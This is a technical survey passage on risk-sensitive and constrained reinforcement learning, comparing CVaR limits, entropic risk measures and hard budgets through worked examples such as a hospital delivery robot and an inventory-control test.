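Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, give a reason for using CVaR that doesn't depend on disliking risk. CVaR is the highest average cost an adversary can cause if it can't make any outcome more than 1/α times as likely. They prove that this still holds when the adversary can only change the transition probabilities and the cap applies to each complete episode. An operator who cares only about average cost, but suspects that the simulator understates some episodes' probabilities by a factor of up to ten, should therefore judge a policy by the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes.

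Suppose a robot crashes on 3% of its shifts, and each crash incurs a loss of 100 while a quiet shift incurs none. The average loss is 3 per shift. With α = 0.1, the adversary can raise the chance of a crash to 30%, leaving a 70% chance of a quiet shift, so the average loss becomes 30. The worst ten shifts in a hundred consist of three crashes and seven quiet shifts, so averaging over them also gives 30. In general, a loss $L$ with probability $p$ has a CVaR of $L\min(1,p/\alpha)$.

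The adversary has to share the factor of ten among all the steps of an episode. Suppose a crash requires two failures in a row: the sensor misses a visitor, with probability 10%, and then the brakes respond late, with probability 30%. The adversary can multiply the first probability by five and the second by two, or apply the whole factor to the first. Either way, the chance of a crash is 30%. If the adversary could multiply by up to ten at each step separately, as in many robust planning methods, both failures would become certain and the average cost would be 100. Chow and colleagues consider such methods very conservative because the methods allow the worst to happen at every step.

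In another test, a simulated vehicle crossed a grid with 80 obstacles. The researchers computed two plans from the original map, then gave each obstacle an even chance of moving to a neighbouring cell. The risk-neutral plan failed in more than 120 of 400 runs, while a plan that minimised CVaR at α = 0.11 failed in five. On successful runs, the cautious plan's cost was only about 4% higher. The theorem doesn't fully explain this improvement. Its adversary can only change the probabilities of episodes that were already possible, whereas a moved obstacle can cause a collision where the map showed open ground. The cautious route probably did well because it stayed further from obstacles.

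Ni and Lai (2024), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, combine tail risk with uncertainty about the model. If the true probability of an outcome may be up to $K$ times the modelled one, the worst possible CVaR at level α equals the CVaR at level α/$K$ in the original model. In the crash example, doubling the chance of a crash from 3% to 6% raises CVaR at α = 0.1 from 30 to 60. Keeping the chance at 3% and halving α to 0.05 also gives 60.

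They also use *entropic value at risk*, which limits the overall distance between the two distributions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but does not cap how much more likely the adversary can make any one outcome. This makes it far stricter about rare events. At α = 0.1, the adversary can raise the chance of the crash from 3% to about 80%.

Supporters of the risk-sensitive approach can use the theorem to answer the objection that it counts severity twice. In the earlier example, the CVaR limit rejected route Y, which broke a hip on 1% of shifts. If the limit's extra weight on the worst outcomes reflects doubt about the 1% figure, it doesn't duplicate the severity score, because at 500 units per hip, a true rate of 10% would raise Y's average harm from 5 units per shift to 50. But this doubt should shrink with experience. After a year of 14,600 independent shifts, the hospital would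 have counted about 146 broken hips and would know the rate to within roughly a sixth of its value. An allowance for a tenfold error would then be hard to justify. The argument from model error is therefore strongest before a robot enters service, and for harms too rare for their rates to be estimated from experience.

### From a risk measure to a constraint

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, move CVaR from the objective to the constraint. They also treat limits on the chance of a high total cost. For CVaR, they prove that the threshold can become one more quantity to optimise alongside the policy. In terms of return and harm, training looks for a policy and a threshold that maximise

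$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\left(z+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(C-z)^+\big]-d\right),$$

while λ rises or falls as in the ordinary Lagrangian method. The threshold moves up if more than a fraction α of recent episodes exceeded it, and down if fewer did. For the policy, harm below the threshold is free and each unit above it costs λ/α, or 10λ at α = 0.1. To know which price applies, the agent has to track its cost during the episode.

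Chow and colleagues prove that training converges to a local optimum. For the hospital robot, training could therefore end at the policy with a threshold of zero and a return of 10.75. In an online advertising task, their CVaR-constrained agents kept worst-case revenue above the company's yearly target.

The spectral-risk method is designed to find a global optimum, and it allows limits more general than CVaR. A *spectral risk measure* is a weighted average of outcomes in which worse outcomes never get less weight than better ones. CVaR at α = 0.1, for example, gives equal weight to each of the worst 10% of outcomes and no weight to the rest. The method approximates the chosen weights with a step function and gives each step its own threshold. It then learns a probability distribution over sets of thresholds, giving more probability to sets whose policies have high returns within the limits.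 Because it keeps trying different sets, it can recover from a poor starting point. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* proves convergence to an optimum for problems with finitely many states and actions, but the proof doesn't extend to the neural networks in its robot experiments.

Another generalisation keeps the form of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula and changes the function that penalises the excess:

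$$\min_z\big\{z+\mathbb{E}[g(C-z)]\big\}.$$

Measures of this kind are *optimised certainty equivalents*. The choice $g(u)=u$ gives the average, $g(u)=u^+/\alpha$ gives CVaR, and $g(u)=(e^{\beta u}-1)/\beta$ gives entropic risk.

In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) apply such measures to the harm at individual steps, so that CVaR at α = 0.1 concerns the worst tenth of steps. This makes the problem much easier, because at any fixed threshold it is an ordinary CMDP with a modified harm function at each step. They prove that the problem has no duality gap if some policy satisfies the limits with a margin. Their method can use a standard algorithm such as PPO for the policy updates.

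However, a limit on moments can't prevent harm from piling up in a few shifts. If later steps count as much as earlier ones, the robot that takes the short route at a quarter of its corridor crossings has the same share of harmful moments however it spreads those crossings over shifts. But the CVaR of its episode cost can range from 25 to 100, depending on the spread. Lee and colleagues' constraint therefore suits harms such as the force of a single impact better than harms that build up.

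### Why entropic limits have no fixed price

Under an average limit, the Lagrangian method works because a fixed λ leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r-\lambda c$. Ghosh and Moharrami explain why this breaks down for an entropic limit. They study a benefit that must stay above some level. For a cost that must stay below $d$, the penalised objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta C}\big]-d\right).$$

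Rewards add up from step to step, but the exponential of cost multiplies. At β = 0.1, the next unit of harm raises $e^{\beta C}$ about 2.7 times as much for a robot that has caused 10 units as for one that has caused none. Howard and Matheson could ignore this factor because it applied equally to everything they compared. Here it applies to the harm but not to the deliveries, so the weight of harm relative to deliveries changes during a shift. No fixed reward of the form $r-\lambda c$ can represent that change. Ghosh and Moharrami also give an example in which the best policy has to use the history of the episode as well as the current state.

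A second failure is that an entropic limit can leave a duality gap. The proof that average limits have no gap relies on cost being linear in the occupancy measure, and entropic risk isn't. The hospital robot has a gap when β = 0.1 and the budget is 25. Each behaviour's cost is the same from shift to shift, so its entropic risk equals its cost. The logarithm makes the entropic risk of a mixture at least as high as the weighted average of the separate risks, so no mixture has a better penalised score than the best single behaviour. For every λ that behaviour is A or B, as under the average limit. The lowest of these best scores is 17.5, at λ = 0.3. The best return within the entropic limit is only about 15.005, and it comes from running C on nearly every shift, which adjusting λ will never lead the agent to do.

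In this example, the logarithm alone causes the gap. Because the logarithm is increasing, the limit is equivalent to $\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta C}]\le e^{\beta d}$, and this average is linear in the shares of A, B and C. When the penalty is applied to this average, the lowest best score is 15.005 and the gap disappears. The same rewrite works for tasks with many steps once the state includes the running total of cost.

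Ghosh and Moharrami instead use the certainty-equivalent form, add a budget variable to the state and search over a grid of thresholds. They also cap the multiplier, because without strong duality it isn't guaranteed to stay bounded. They prove that the total shortfall in return and the total violation grow no faster than about $K^{3/4}$ over $K$ training episodes, compared with the usual rate of $K^{1/2}$ for limits on averages. With 16 times as many episodes, their bound grows eightfold, while the usual bound grows fourfold. Their bound also grows exponentially with episode length and the degree of caution.

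Their experiment on a five-by-five grid suggests that the method can be too cautious. With a required benefit of 2.2, its return was 2.80 at a risk parameter of 0.0001 but only 1.95 at 0.01. At 0.01, its risk-adjusted benefit was 2.76, which is more than required. For totals this small, both parameters are close to risk-neutral, so the two limits should permit almost the same policies. Most of the lost return therefore probably comes from the training method, not the limit.

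### The choice of α and the harm outside the tail

Critics object that α is arbitrary, and there is no theorem showing that the worst tenth matters more than the worst twentieth. Rockafellar and Uryasev list 10%, 5% and 1% as the usual choices. The choice among these hardly matters for the hospital robot, whose return is 15.16 at α = 0.1, 15.08 at 0.05 and 15.02 at 0.01. The robot runs mainly C at any α below about 0.84.

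In the crash example, by contrast, the choice of α determines whether the policy meets the limit. A 3% chance of a cost of 100 breaks a CVaR limit of 25 at α = 0.1 but satisfies it at α = 0.12. A designer who can't defend one figure over the other has no good basis for accepting or rejecting the policy. The model-error theorem at least gives engineers a way to check their choice of α. If past simulators have understated crash rates by up to a factor of five, an α of 0.2 covers the error, and an α of 0.1 leaves a margin.

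The other common objection is that CVaR doesn't account for outcomes outside the tail. At α = 0.1, a CVaR limit of 25 allows a policy that causes 24 units of harm on every shift but rules out the crash policy, whose average harm is only an eighth as large. CVaR is never below the average, so the limit also keeps average harm within 25. This partly answers the objection, but it doesn't help a hospital that would prefer the rare crash to constant crowding.

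Such a hospital can use a spectral measure that gives some weight to every outcome. With half the weight on the average and half on CVaR, the steady policy scores 24 and the crash policy 16.5, so a limit of 20 would reverse the decision. The hospital could instead combine a limit on the average with limits on the worst tenth and the worst hundredth of shifts. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, suggest using CVaR limits at several levels to shape the whole distribution of profits and losses.

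Each added limit needs its own budget and threshold. At any α above zero, it still allows a disaster if it is rare enough, just as the limit at α = 0.1 allowed the crowded corridor on one shift in 160.

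## The case for never exceeding the budget

Supporters of a hard budget think that some limits should hold without exception. A law that caps radiation dose applies to each worker, so an employer can't comply by keeping only the average dose, or the average of the highest tenth of doses, under the cap. An overloaded crane breaks its load limit even if the operator rarely overloads it. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of aircraft, for which a 0.99 probability of landing safely may not be enough. Supporters therefore want to rule out violations of such limits, not just make them unlikely. A hard budget also means the designer doesn't have to justify a choice of risk level α.

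### Limits that end the episode

A battery is a different kind of limit, because a robot that reaches it stops. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) shows how a method designed to limit average cost can fail here. The agent has a budget of 0.5 and chooses between two actions. The first always costs 0.5 and leads to a reward of 0.5. The second costs 0 or 1 with equal probability and leads to a reward of 0.8. Both cost 0.5 on average, so both satisfy an average limit, and the method settles on the second for its higher reward. But a cost of 1 ends the episode before the agent collects any reward, so the second action yields only 0.4 on average. However long the agent trains, it keeps getting an average of 0.1 less per episode than the first action would give.

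This shows that the designer has to model the stop, but not that the budget has to be hard. If the second reward were 1.2, that action would earn 0.6 on average, and an agent that maximised average reward would be right to choose it, even though it would run out of budget half the time. A risk-neutral designer can therefore deal adequately with a battery limit by modelling the stop and any harm that a stranded robot does. A hard budget matters more for limits that an agent can break but must not, such as a legal dose or a load rating.

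A limit of this kind can also apply to money. In *Welfare Maximization Algorithm for Solving Budget-Constrained Multi-Component POMDPs*, Vora, Grussing and colleagues (2023) plan the upkeep of a building under a fixed total budget. At each step, the planner leaves a component alone, inspects it or repairs it, and the state includes the money spent so far. Components deteriorate at random, but the price of each action is known in advance, so the planner can rule out overspending. Radiation and collisions are harder to limit this way, because the radiation or collisions that result from an action depend partly on chance.

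### Planning for the worst outcome

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be a treacherous basis for decisions and proposed the *minimax* criterion instead. It selects the policy whose worst possible total cost is lowest. The accompanying algorithm, Q̂-learning, keeps an estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$ of the worst total cost that can follow action $a$ in state $s$. The estimates start low. After each step, with cost $c$ and next state $s'$, the agent sets

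$$\hat Q(s,a)\leftarrow\max\Big\{\hat Q(s,a),\; c+\gamma\min_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate part of the way towards each new figure, so it approaches an average. Q̂-learning changes its estimate only when the new figure is higher, and then adopts that figure. If crossing a corridor uses 1 unit of the budget on 999 trips and 60 on one, and the task ends there, the estimate rises to 60 after the bad trip and never falls. The agent doesn't need to estimate how likely the bad trip is. However, a single faulty sensor reading of 60 would also raise the estimate permanently.

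A hospital robot that minimised worst-case harm would take the service tunnel (A) on every shift, because that route causes no harm. A hard budget of 25 is less strict because it lets the robot use the back corridor (C) and make more deliveries.

CVaR and entropic risk both approach the worst case as caution increases. CVaR at level α always lies between VaR at α and the worst case. As α shrinks to zero, VaR rises to the worst case and CVaR must follow. For entropic risk, take any cost $b$ below the worst case and let $p$ be the probability of a cost above $b$, which is greater than zero. Then

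$$b+\frac{\log p}{\beta}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta C}\big]\;\le\;\operatorname{ess\,sup} C .$$

As β grows, the term with $\log p$ goes to zero. Since we can choose $b$ as close to the worst case as we like, entropic risk also approaches the worst case.

When the worst outcome is rare, CVaR and entropic risk come close to its cost only at extreme settings. If a crash costs 100 and happens on one shift in a million, CVaR is 0.001 at α = 0.1 and reaches 100 only when α is one in a million. Entropic risk is about 0.2 at β = 0.1, 86 at β = 1 and 98.6 at β = 10.

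The hospital robot's behaviour also changes gradually with α. Under a CVaR limit of 25, with α of 0.1 or less, it uses the crowded corridor (B) on a share α/16 of shifts. At α = 0.001 that is one shift in 16,000, or about once every 400 days at 40 shifts a day, and the return is almost exactly the 15 that the hard budget allows. The difference hardly matters if the limit is only the hospital's own standard, but if it is a legal limit, the robot still breaks the law about once a year.

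A hard budget is also more robust to model errors, because it holds however wrong the model's probabilities are. It can still fail if the model omits a possible outcome.

### Penalties for spending too much

To train an agent to keep a hard budget, Sootla and colleagues include the remaining budget in the state, an idea they take from classical control theory. The remaining budget starts at $z_0=d$ and falls with each cost, so that without discounting $z_{t+1}=z_t-c_t$. Because costs are never negative, an agent that has overspent stays overspent, and a limit on the total is the same as requiring $z_t\ge 0$ at every step. The method then changes the reward to

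$$\tilde r_t=\begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t\ge 0,\\ -n & \text{if } z_t<0,\end{cases}$$

where $n$ is a large penalty. An engineer can make this change in the simulator and leave the learning algorithm alone. One policy can also serve several budgets, because the budget is just the starting value of $z$.

The guarantee holds when the penalty is infinite. Even a tiny chance of an infinite loss makes the average loss infinite, so if the best policy has a finite average loss, it stays within the budget with probability one, and no other policy that does so has a higher average return. Training has to use a finite $n$, which can make a small risk of exceeding the budget worthwhile. Suppose a shortcut gains five deliveries but has a one-in-10,000 chance of putting the robot over budget for the last step of its shift. At $n=200$, the average penalty is 0.02, so the agent takes the shortcut,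 and $n$ would have to exceed 50,000 to deter it. In the paper's tests on a double pendulum, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of unusually costly episodes, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more of them. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems in training.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, subtract λ times the episode cost from the return, but only in episodes that go over budget. A constant penalty on every unit of harm could never make the back corridor (C) the hospital robot's best choice, but this one can. A scores 10, C scores 15 and B scores 40 − 100λ, so C is best at any λ above 0.25.

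They also prove a bound on the harm that a finite λ can leave. Over-budget episodes add at most

$$\frac{R_{\text{free}}-R_{\text{hard}}}{\lambda}$$

to the average cost, where $R_{\text{free}}$ is the best return with no limit and $R_{\text{hard}}$ is the best return under the hard budget. With returns of 40 and 15 and a budget of 25, this means that fewer than one shift in λ can go over budget. At λ = 1,000, for example, the bound allows just under one in a thousand. It reaches zero only for an infinite penalty, which Jiang and colleagues prove is equivalent to a worst-case limit.

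In Sauté RL's navigation tests, a few episodes still went over budget, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't prevent violations during training. This is a serious gap if the limit must never be broken, because an agent that learns from penalties has to go over budget to receive them. It needs to make those mistakes in a simulator or learn from records of what others have done.

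### Keeping enough budget in reserve

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, take the second approach. Their method, *budget-conditioned reachability*, learns from existing records and works out in advance how much budget the agent needs to hold back. Leaving out discounting, it has five steps:

1. Ignore reward and estimate $V(s)$, the lowest average cost that the agent can still achieve from state $s$. Also estimate $Q(s,a)$, the average cost of taking action $a$ first and being as careful as possible afterwards.
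2. Call a state $s$ with remaining budget $\delta$ safe if $V(s)\le\delta$.
3. In a safe state, remove every action with $Q(s,a)>\delta$.
4. Among the remaining actions, choose the one that leads to the most reward.
5. Update the budget and repeat.

Suppose the hospital robot reaches a junction with 10 units left. The main corridor would use 8, and the most careful route home from its far end would use another 4. That total of 12 is over the budget, so the method removes the option. The back corridor would use 5, leaving 5 for a route home that needs 3, so the method keeps it.

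If nothing is random, subtracting each cost from the budget is enough. An action that passes the check always leaves at least as much budget as the next state requires, so the robot never runs out of permitted actions. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that every run then stays within the budget. They also prove that the check never removes an action that belongs to a fixed plan within the budget, so it doesn't reduce the reward the robot can earn within the budget.

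With randomness, the guarantee covers only average discounted cost. Suppose the robot has 10 units left and can take a lift to a ward. Half the time the ward is clear and the robot can get home at no cost. Otherwise it is crowded, and even the most careful route home costs 16. The average is 8, so the check permits the lift. But if the ward is crowded, the robot needs 16 units and has only 10. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore replace simple subtraction with the update

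$$\delta'=V(s')+\delta-Q(s,a).$$

The robot now has a budget of 2 if the ward is clear and 18 if it is crowded. The average is still 10, but the robot may exceed its original budget when the ward is crowded.

A designer who wants a true hard budget can replace the averages in the check with worst cases, as in Heger's method. Let $W(s)$ be the lowest cost that the agent can guarantee from state $s$, and allow action $a$ only if

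$$c(s,a,s')+W(s')\le\delta\quad\text{for every possible next state } s'.$$

The lift then fails the check because 16 is more than 10. Simple subtraction works again, since any permitted action leaves enough budget whatever happens next. But $W$ is hard to find, because it requires a complete list of possible outcomes, and past records may not include the worst one.

Brahmanage and Kumar tested the version based on averages. In a small grid world, it matched the best possible policy when movement was reliable and earned slightly less when movement was noisy. They then trained neural networks on 38 standard tasks. The neural network version applies the check indirectly. It trains on recorded steps paired with budgets large enough to permit them, and relies on the policy staying close to those examples. Average cost was within the limit on all 38 tasks, and the method outperformed every competitor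 on 16 of them. On one button-pressing task, however, cost averaged 0.79 of the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10. Since cost can't be negative, with a spread that large some results must have been over the limit.

Another test used about two years of ship-tracking data from the Singapore Strait. The agent steered one ship through congested traffic while the other ships repeated their recorded paths. It incurred a cost of one unit each time it came within 555 metres of another vessel. The agent's rate of close encounters was 26%, compared with 30% for the human captains, and it reached its goal on 88% of trips. A competing method had a rate of only 11% but never reached the goal. These results suggest that the method balances safety and progress well, but they are not evidence that it can stay within a hard budget.

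### Unbounded noise and remote dangers

Sometimes no policy can stay within a hard budget. Suppose gusts of wind add a normally distributed (Gaussian) force to a crane's load. The normal distribution has no upper limit, so every lift has some chance of exceeding the crane's rating. If the penalty for exceeding it is infinite, every policy that lifts anything has an infinitely bad score, so careful and reckless policies score the same. Sootla and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the best policy to have a finite score. Yet they give Gaussian noise as an example that satisfies another of their assumptions.

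Control engineers usually respond by limiting the disturbances they treat as possible. In minimax control, the designer specifies a set of disturbances instead of their probabilities, and an adversary chooses the worst one from that set (Bertsekas, 2025). The guarantee holds as long as every disturbance that occurs is in the set. Suppose the hospital plans for errors of up to six standard deviations in the robot's movements. If the errors are normally distributed, only about two in a billion are larger. With one error a second, half-hour shifts and 14,600 shifts a year, there is about a 5% chance each year of at least one error outside the set. By choosing this set, the designer has therefore accepted a small probability of failure.

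A hard budget can also rule out a route because of a very unlikely outcome. Suppose one route uses 24 units of the budget on every shift, while another uses none except on one shift in a billion, when it uses 26. Under a hard budget of 25, the robot must take the first route, even though the second is almost always harmless and its worst case is only slightly worse. This is hard to defend if the units measure minor annoyance to visitors, but it makes more sense if 25 is the point at which a cable snaps.

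Jiang and colleagues consider the hard rule too conservative. In their example, the budget is 4. Two routes each earn 8 and cost 5, and a third earns 3 and costs 3. A hard budget permits only the third, for a return of 3. Under an average limit, an agent could take one of the costlier routes half the time and the third route the other half, for an average return of 5.5. But this doesn't settle whether the hard rule is too strict, because if a cost of 5 breaks the law, the agent can't legally earn the extra reward.

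Supporters of hard budgets can reply that the agent is free to pursue reward as long as it can still finish within the budget. Suppose a shift has 50 crossings and a budget of 25 units. Each crossing has a short route that uses one unit on one trip in ten and a long route that uses none. A plan fixed in advance can take the short route at only 25 crossings, because every short trip might use a unit. An agent that tracks its budget can keep taking the short route until it has used 25 units. That happens before the last crossing on fewer than one shift in a trillion, so the agent gives up almost no reward by keeping to the hard budget.

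The agent has this freedom because each mistake is small and a safe route is always available. Tracking the budget doesn't help if a single accident can exceed it. If the only route to a ward passes a staircase where the robot might fall on someone below, the hospital has to block off the stairs, keep the robot away from the ward, or accept some probability of an accident.

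## When the best policy stays the same and when it changes

A CVaR limit or a hard budget sometimes reduces the number of deliveries the hospital robot makes, and sometimes doesn't. Whether it does depends on the task. The reasons are easiest to see in problems small enough to solve exactly, because a difference between two policies there can't be due to poor training.

A policy's average cost never exceeds its CVaR, and its CVaR never exceeds its worst-case cost. A policy that meets the hard budget therefore also meets the CVaR limit, and one that meets the CVaR limit also meets the average limit. If the best policy under the average limit also meets the hard budget, it is the best policy under all three, because every policy allowed under the stricter limits is also allowed under the average limit.

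### Where the limits agree

The simplest case in which the best policy stays the same is a budget that doesn't bind, such as the hospital robot's budget of 100. The policy can also stay the same when the budget does bind. If the robot takes the short route at every fourth corridor crossing, the average limit prevents it from doing so more often. Every shift also stays within the hard budget, so the stricter limits don't change the policy.

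The limits also agree if outcomes don't vary, because the average, the CVaR and the worst case of a constant all equal that constant. However, the agent can create variation by choosing at random. The hospital robot's three behaviours have fixed costs, but its best policy under the average limit tossed a coin between two of them. If the hospital banned coin tosses, the robot would pick the back corridor under all three limits with a budget of 25, so the disagreement in this example comes entirely from randomness that the robot adds.

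Where outcomes do vary, one policy may still be better at every quantile. If one policy's VaR is no higher than another's at any level, its worst case can't be higher either, and nor can its average or CVaR, which are both averages of VaR over a range of levels. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, note that the mean, VaR and CVaR are all consistent with this ordering, which is called stochastic dominance. Entropic risk is too, because the exponential rises with cost. For example, slowing down at blind corners might reduce harm on both quiet and busy shifts, without reducing deliveries if the robot would otherwise have had to wait for a lift. A policy with the highest average return and the lowest cost at every quantile is the best choice under any limit that some policy can meet.

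A policy can have both the lowest average cost and the lowest average cost in the worst periods without dominating the others. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, compared all 216 deterministic policies for running a battery that stores renewable energy, with random supply and demand. They measured each policy's average cost per period and its conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average cost of the worst tenth of periods. One policy, which cycles through three storage levels, had both the lowest average cost (7.92) and the lowest CVaR (18.41), so an operator of this battery doesn't have to trade one off against the other.

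### A sure 8 or a probable 10

Suppose an agent can take a sure return of 8 or a gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. The gamble averages 9, so a risk-neutral agent takes it. An agent that maximises the entropic measure values the gamble at

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\big(0.9\,e^{-10\beta}+0.1\big).$$

| β | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 9.00 | gamble |
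| 0.05 | 8.74 | gamble |
| 0.1 | 8.41 | gamble |
| 0.151 | 8.00 | either |
| 0.2 | 7.53 | sure 8 |
| 0.5 | 4.49 | sure 8 |

As β rises, the agent values the gamble less and less, but it acts exactly like a risk-neutral agent until β reaches about 0.151, when it switches abruptly to the safer option. It values the two options equally at that point, yet switching lowers the average return from 9 to 8 and raises the worst return from 0 to 8.

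For an agent that maximises CVaR, the worst fraction α of outcomes contains all the zeros, as long as α is at least 0.1, and tens make up the rest. The gamble is then worth

$$\frac{10\,(\alpha-0.1)}{\alpha}=10-\frac{1}{\alpha},$$

which drops below 8 once α falls below 0.5. At α = 0.1 the gamble is worth nothing, so the agent would prefer even a sure return of 1. This is a much more drastic kind of caution than β = 0.2, although both lead to the sure 8 here.

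The switching point depends on how much average return the agent gives up by choosing the safe option. If the sure return were 8.9, the entropic agent would switch at a β of about 0.021 and the CVaR agent at an α of about 0.91. If it were 9, the averages would be tied and even the slightest caution would make the agent choose the safe option. Slight caution therefore leaves the choice unchanged only when the risk-neutral choice has a clearly higher average return.

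Repetition can reverse the CVaR agent's choice. Suppose the agent must commit to one of the two options for 100 independent rounds and judges the total. The sure option gives 800. The gamble averages 900, and the worst tenth of its totals average about 845, so the agent that refused a single gamble at α = 0.1 now accepts 100 of them. Rigter (2022) also makes this argument from large numbers in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*.

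The entropic agent still takes the 800 at β = 0.2. The entropic value of a sum of independent returns is the sum of their entropic values, so the hundred gambles are worth only 753 to it. The agent would gamble if it evaluated the average return per round instead of the total, because dividing the returns by 100 has the same effect on its choice as dividing β by 100. Whether a long run makes caution irrelevant therefore depends on the risk measure and the quantity it is applied to.

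In tasks that never end, a run's average settles to a constant, so applying CVaR to it would usually add nothing to the ordinary objective. *Burning RED* (Rojas and Lee, 2024) instead defines CVaR on the reward at a single step, as Wang and colleagues do for cost. This version can still distinguish between policies in an endless run, but it measures risk at individual steps rather than over whole runs.

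### Steering against noise

Control engineers have long known a class of problems in which random disturbances, however large, don't affect the best risk-neutral policy. In *linear-quadratic control*, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus noise, and the costs are squares. Suppose a robot is a distance $x$ to one side of its lane. It applies a correction $u$, and its wheels slip by a random amount $w$, which is normally distributed with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. It ends up at $x+u+w$ and pays $u^2$ for the effort plus the square of its final distance from the lane. The average cost is

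$$u^2+(x+u)^2+\sigma^2 .$$

The noise adds $\sigma^2$ whatever the robot does, so the best correction is $u=-x/2$ whether the floor is dry or icy. Over many steps, the noise term still doesn't depend on the robot's corrections, so the best policy is again the same on both floors.

For an agent that minimises the entropic risk of the cost, the noise doesn't separate out. As long as $2\beta\sigma^2<1$, its score is

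$$u^2+\frac{(x+u)^2}{1-2\beta\sigma^2}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\log(1-2\beta\sigma^2),$$

and the best correction is

$$u=-\frac{x}{2\,(1-\beta\sigma^2)} .$$

At β = 0.1, the robot corrects 50% of its error when there is no noise, 56% when σ = 1 and 83% when σ = 2. Once σ² reaches 5, the entropic risk is infinite however much the robot corrects.

The cautious robot steers harder because the same slip changes the squared distance more when the robot is further from the lane. The variance of the squared distance is $4(x+u)^2\sigma^2+2\sigma^4$, and a larger correction shrinks the first term. The extra effort raises the robot's average cost. If both robots start exactly in the lane, neither acts, however slippery the floor is, because no action would reduce the variance. The amount of noise alone is therefore a poor guide to whether caution changes what the robot does.

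The risk-neutral result depends on the noise being independent of the action. If the size of the slip grew in proportion to the correction, so that the robot slipped by $uw$, the best risk-neutral correction would be $-x/(2+\sigma^2)$. A risk-neutral robot would then steer more gently on ice.

### How much caution it takes to change a policy

The sudden switch in the sure-thing example is typical of entropic agents. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) prove that in any problem with finitely many states, actions and steps, the optimal policy is piecewise constant in the risk parameter β. As β rises, one policy stays optimal over an interval until another replaces it at a *breakpoint*. This sequence of policies, which they call the *optimality front*, is finite. A policy can also stop being optimal and become optimal again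 at a higher β.

They also bound how far β can move before anything changes. (They write caution as a negative β; here it is positive.) Suppose each reward lies between −1 and 1, and $h$ steps remain. For each state and step, let $A$ be the amount by which the best action beats a given alternative on average, if the agent behaves optimally afterwards. If the risk-neutral policy is unique, it stays optimal for every β up to

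$$\Delta=2\,\min\frac{A}{h^2},$$

where the minimum runs over all states, steps and alternatives.

This follows because a total of $h$ such rewards lies in a range of width $2h$, which puts its entropic value at most $\beta h^2/2$ below its average. Caution can therefore lower the best action's value by no more than $\beta h^2/2$, and it never raises the alternative's value above its average. The best action stays best as long as $\beta h^2/2$ is less than $A$. Working backwards from the last step extends the argument to the whole policy.

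If we rescale the sure-thing example so that returns run from −1 to 1, the gamble's lead becomes 0.2. The theorem then guarantees that the best policy stays the same up to β = 0.4, or 0.08 in the original units. The true breakpoint in the original units is 0.151, so the bound is correct but conservative. It also shrinks quickly as tasks get longer. With 100 steps to go and a lead of 0.1, it guarantees no change only up to β = 0.00002. Long tasks can also have wide intervals where the best policy stays the same, but we can't use this theorem to identify them in advance.

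For a starting point above zero, the guaranteed interval extends by

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\min\frac{A_\beta}{h}$$

on each side, where $A_\beta$ is the lead in entropic value. Marthe and colleagues use this to find the whole sequence of policies. Their algorithm starts at zero, jumps to the end of the guaranteed interval, recalculates the leads and jumps again. Close to a breakpoint the jumps become tiny, so it switches to a fixed minimum step until the best action changes. In their test, this needed up to 15 times fewer evaluations than trying evenly spaced values of β.

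The policy usually changes very little at a breakpoint. If the rewards and transition probabilities are drawn independently from, say, uniform distributions, then with probability one the policies on either side of a breakpoint differ in a single action, in one state at one time step. Two actions change together only if each ties with its replacement at exactly the same β. This can happen in designed environments, where two wards may have identical layouts. A single changed action can still matter a great deal if it comes at an early junction that every episode passes through.

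All this applies to risk in the objective. Under a limit that binds, the hospital robot's best policy changes with every change in α, because the robot uses the crowded corridor on α/16 of its shifts. If the hospital allowed only deterministic policies, the best policy would again stay the same over ranges of α, because there are finitely many such policies and a small change in α usually leaves the same ones within the limit.

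### Twenty policies for one shop

Marthe and colleagues tested their method on a shop that can stock up to ten units of a single product. In each of ten periods, the shop decides how much to order before it knows the demand. Each sale brings in 4, each order costs 3 plus 2 per unit, and each unit already in stock costs 1 to store. The optimality front for β rising from zero contained 20 policies.

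They then picked the best of the 20 separately for each risk measure. For comparison, they included policies that reapply the risk measure at every step to the value of what comes next.

| | Risk-neutral policy | Best of the 20 | Risk applied at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average profit in the worst 5% of runs | 31.45 | 32.54 | 30.00 |
| Average profit in the worst 10% of runs | 34.68 | 35.56 | 33.80 |
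| Chance of at most half the best average profit | 0.573% | 0.326% | 100% |
| Chance of at most a third of it | 0.0424% | 0.0084% | 0.837% |
| Chance of at most a quarter of it | 0.0111% | 0.0013% | 0.154% |

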